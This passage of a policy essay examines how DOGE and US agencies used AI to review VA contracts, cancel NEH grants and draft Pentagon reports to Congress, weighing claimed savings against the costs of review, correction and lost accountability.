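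Congress sets the aim of these reports, but the Pentagon chooses the source documents. A model's summary of an office's files can't include facts missing from those files. If someone had used the military's target database to draft a report on the Minab site, the draft would have described the site as a base. People who spend weeks gathering facts may notice such a problem, and they will be better prepared for questions at a hearing. However, staff probably spend many of the 200 hours formatting and chasing colleagues for documents, and they learn little from that work.

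This use of AI transfers little authority, since an official can easily edit or reject the draft. But the report may become less useful to the people who demanded it. Congress could reduce that risk by asking for a list of the documents given to the model and the name of the person who checked the result.

### Delay, delegation and written thresholds

Delay also harms people, which critics of efficiency claims sometimes forget. In an email that ProPublica obtained, a senior VA official told DOGE that the department received more than two million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide them. At that rate, about 700,000 veterans are waiting on any given day. A small pilot had brought 3% of recent claims under 30 days, and VA hoped to reach 30%, which would give another 540,000 people a year a decision that quickly.

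Review takes time here too. Ten extra minutes on each of two million claims would add up to 333,000 hours a year. VA could reduce that time by approving clear claims quickly and having its reviewers focus on refusals, an approach similar to Medicare's in its WISeR trial.

Delegation is much older than AI. Ministers sign letters they didn't write, and no agency head could read 1,400 grant files. This is usually acceptable because the person who signs can question the staff and overrule them. McDonald questioned the list but could not overrule the people at DOGE who had made it. This reversed the usual arrangement, since DOGE was supposed to advise him.

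Defenders of these systems can also point out that formal authority has not changed. That argument is somewhat persuasive at VA, where employees reviewed the contracts and largely followed the rules, but not at NEH, where DOGE ignored formal authority.

Written thresholds are an advantage of these systems. Outside experts could criticise the VA tool line by line, and a judge could quote the question that Fox put to ChatGPT, which would be impossible with an official's unwritten hunch. But the VA prompt became public because reporters obtained it and Lavingia posted it online, and the NEH prompt because grant holders went to court. Agencies would have a better claim to transparency if they published such prompts routinely, as Bovens and Zouridis wanted for older systems. Prompts for detecting fraud or choosing targets may have to stay secret, but an auditor could still read them.

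| Question | VA contracts | NEH grants | Reports to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the aim? | The president, as interpreted in Lavingia's prompt | The president, but DOGE widened it to anything that didn't fit the administration's priorities | Congress |
| Who set the threshold? | DOGE staff | Fox | The official who decides what is important enough to include |
| Who chose the data? | Lavingia, within the limits of an old model | Fox and Cavanaugh | The office that writes the report |
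| Who could refuse? | VA staff, some with very little time | In practice, only DOGE | Any official who reviews the draft |
| Who had to explain? | VA, to its inspector general and Congress | The government, after grant holders sued | The Pentagon, to Congress |

Efficiency claims hid a complete transfer of authority at NEH. At VA the transfer was partial, because DOGE's choices determined which contracts looked suspicious and the deadline limited how well anyone could check them. Pentagon officials who praise AI-drafted reports are not hiding such a transfer, but they have not yet shown that the reports still serve their purpose.

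### Costs that the savings leave out

Officials who announce savings from a faster process often leave out the cost of checking it and repairing its mistakes. A fuller calculation would be:

Net saving = spending and staff time avoided − review − correction of errors − replacement of what was still needed

In May 2025 VA told Congress it had terminated 446 contract actions worth $120.9 billion. The inspector general found that 78 had never been terminated and that VA had reinstated another 11, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). One contract VA had listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. VA officials blamed a faulty dashboard and employees who didn't know contracting terms, so the AI tool may not have contributed to these errors.

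The department says the cancellations saved more than $1 billion. The inspector general valued all 435 terminated actions at $1.1 billion, but that figure was their full value, including money VA had already paid. It also left out settlements with contractors, which had reached $10.6 million for the 117 completed cases.

Department of Homeland Security officials claimed that ending 438 contracts could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs. By March 2026 the department had taken back $249 million in committed funds and spent $157 million on settlements and continuing work, a net reduction of $92 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO* (2026). More savings could follow, because most of the contracts would have run for years. But the department still needed many of the services, so it committed $1.7 billion to other contracts for them, according to FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to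 save money* (2026).

DOGE claimed more than $61 billion in savings from 13,476 contracts across the government. GAO found no recorded termination for 2,503 of them, which accounted for $27.4 billion of the claim, according to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026). GAO examined DOGE's cuts in general, so its findings don't show whether AI made the accounting better or worse. They do show that claimed savings should be checked against what happened afterwards.

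Claims about military AI have similar omissions. The comparison between a 20-person targeting cell and one of 2,000 does not account for the consequences of wrong nominations, and the $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save by cutting the testing office does not account for faults that testers might have found. Robodebt's mistakes eventually cost Australia more than officials had hoped to save.

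Agencies can count the mistakes in AI-assisted work only if they record which work was AI-assisted. VA's inspector general found that the department had no way to identify which patient records staff had written with the help of AI chat tools. VA could estimate how many minutes the tools save its doctors, but it can't find those records to count the mistakes in them.
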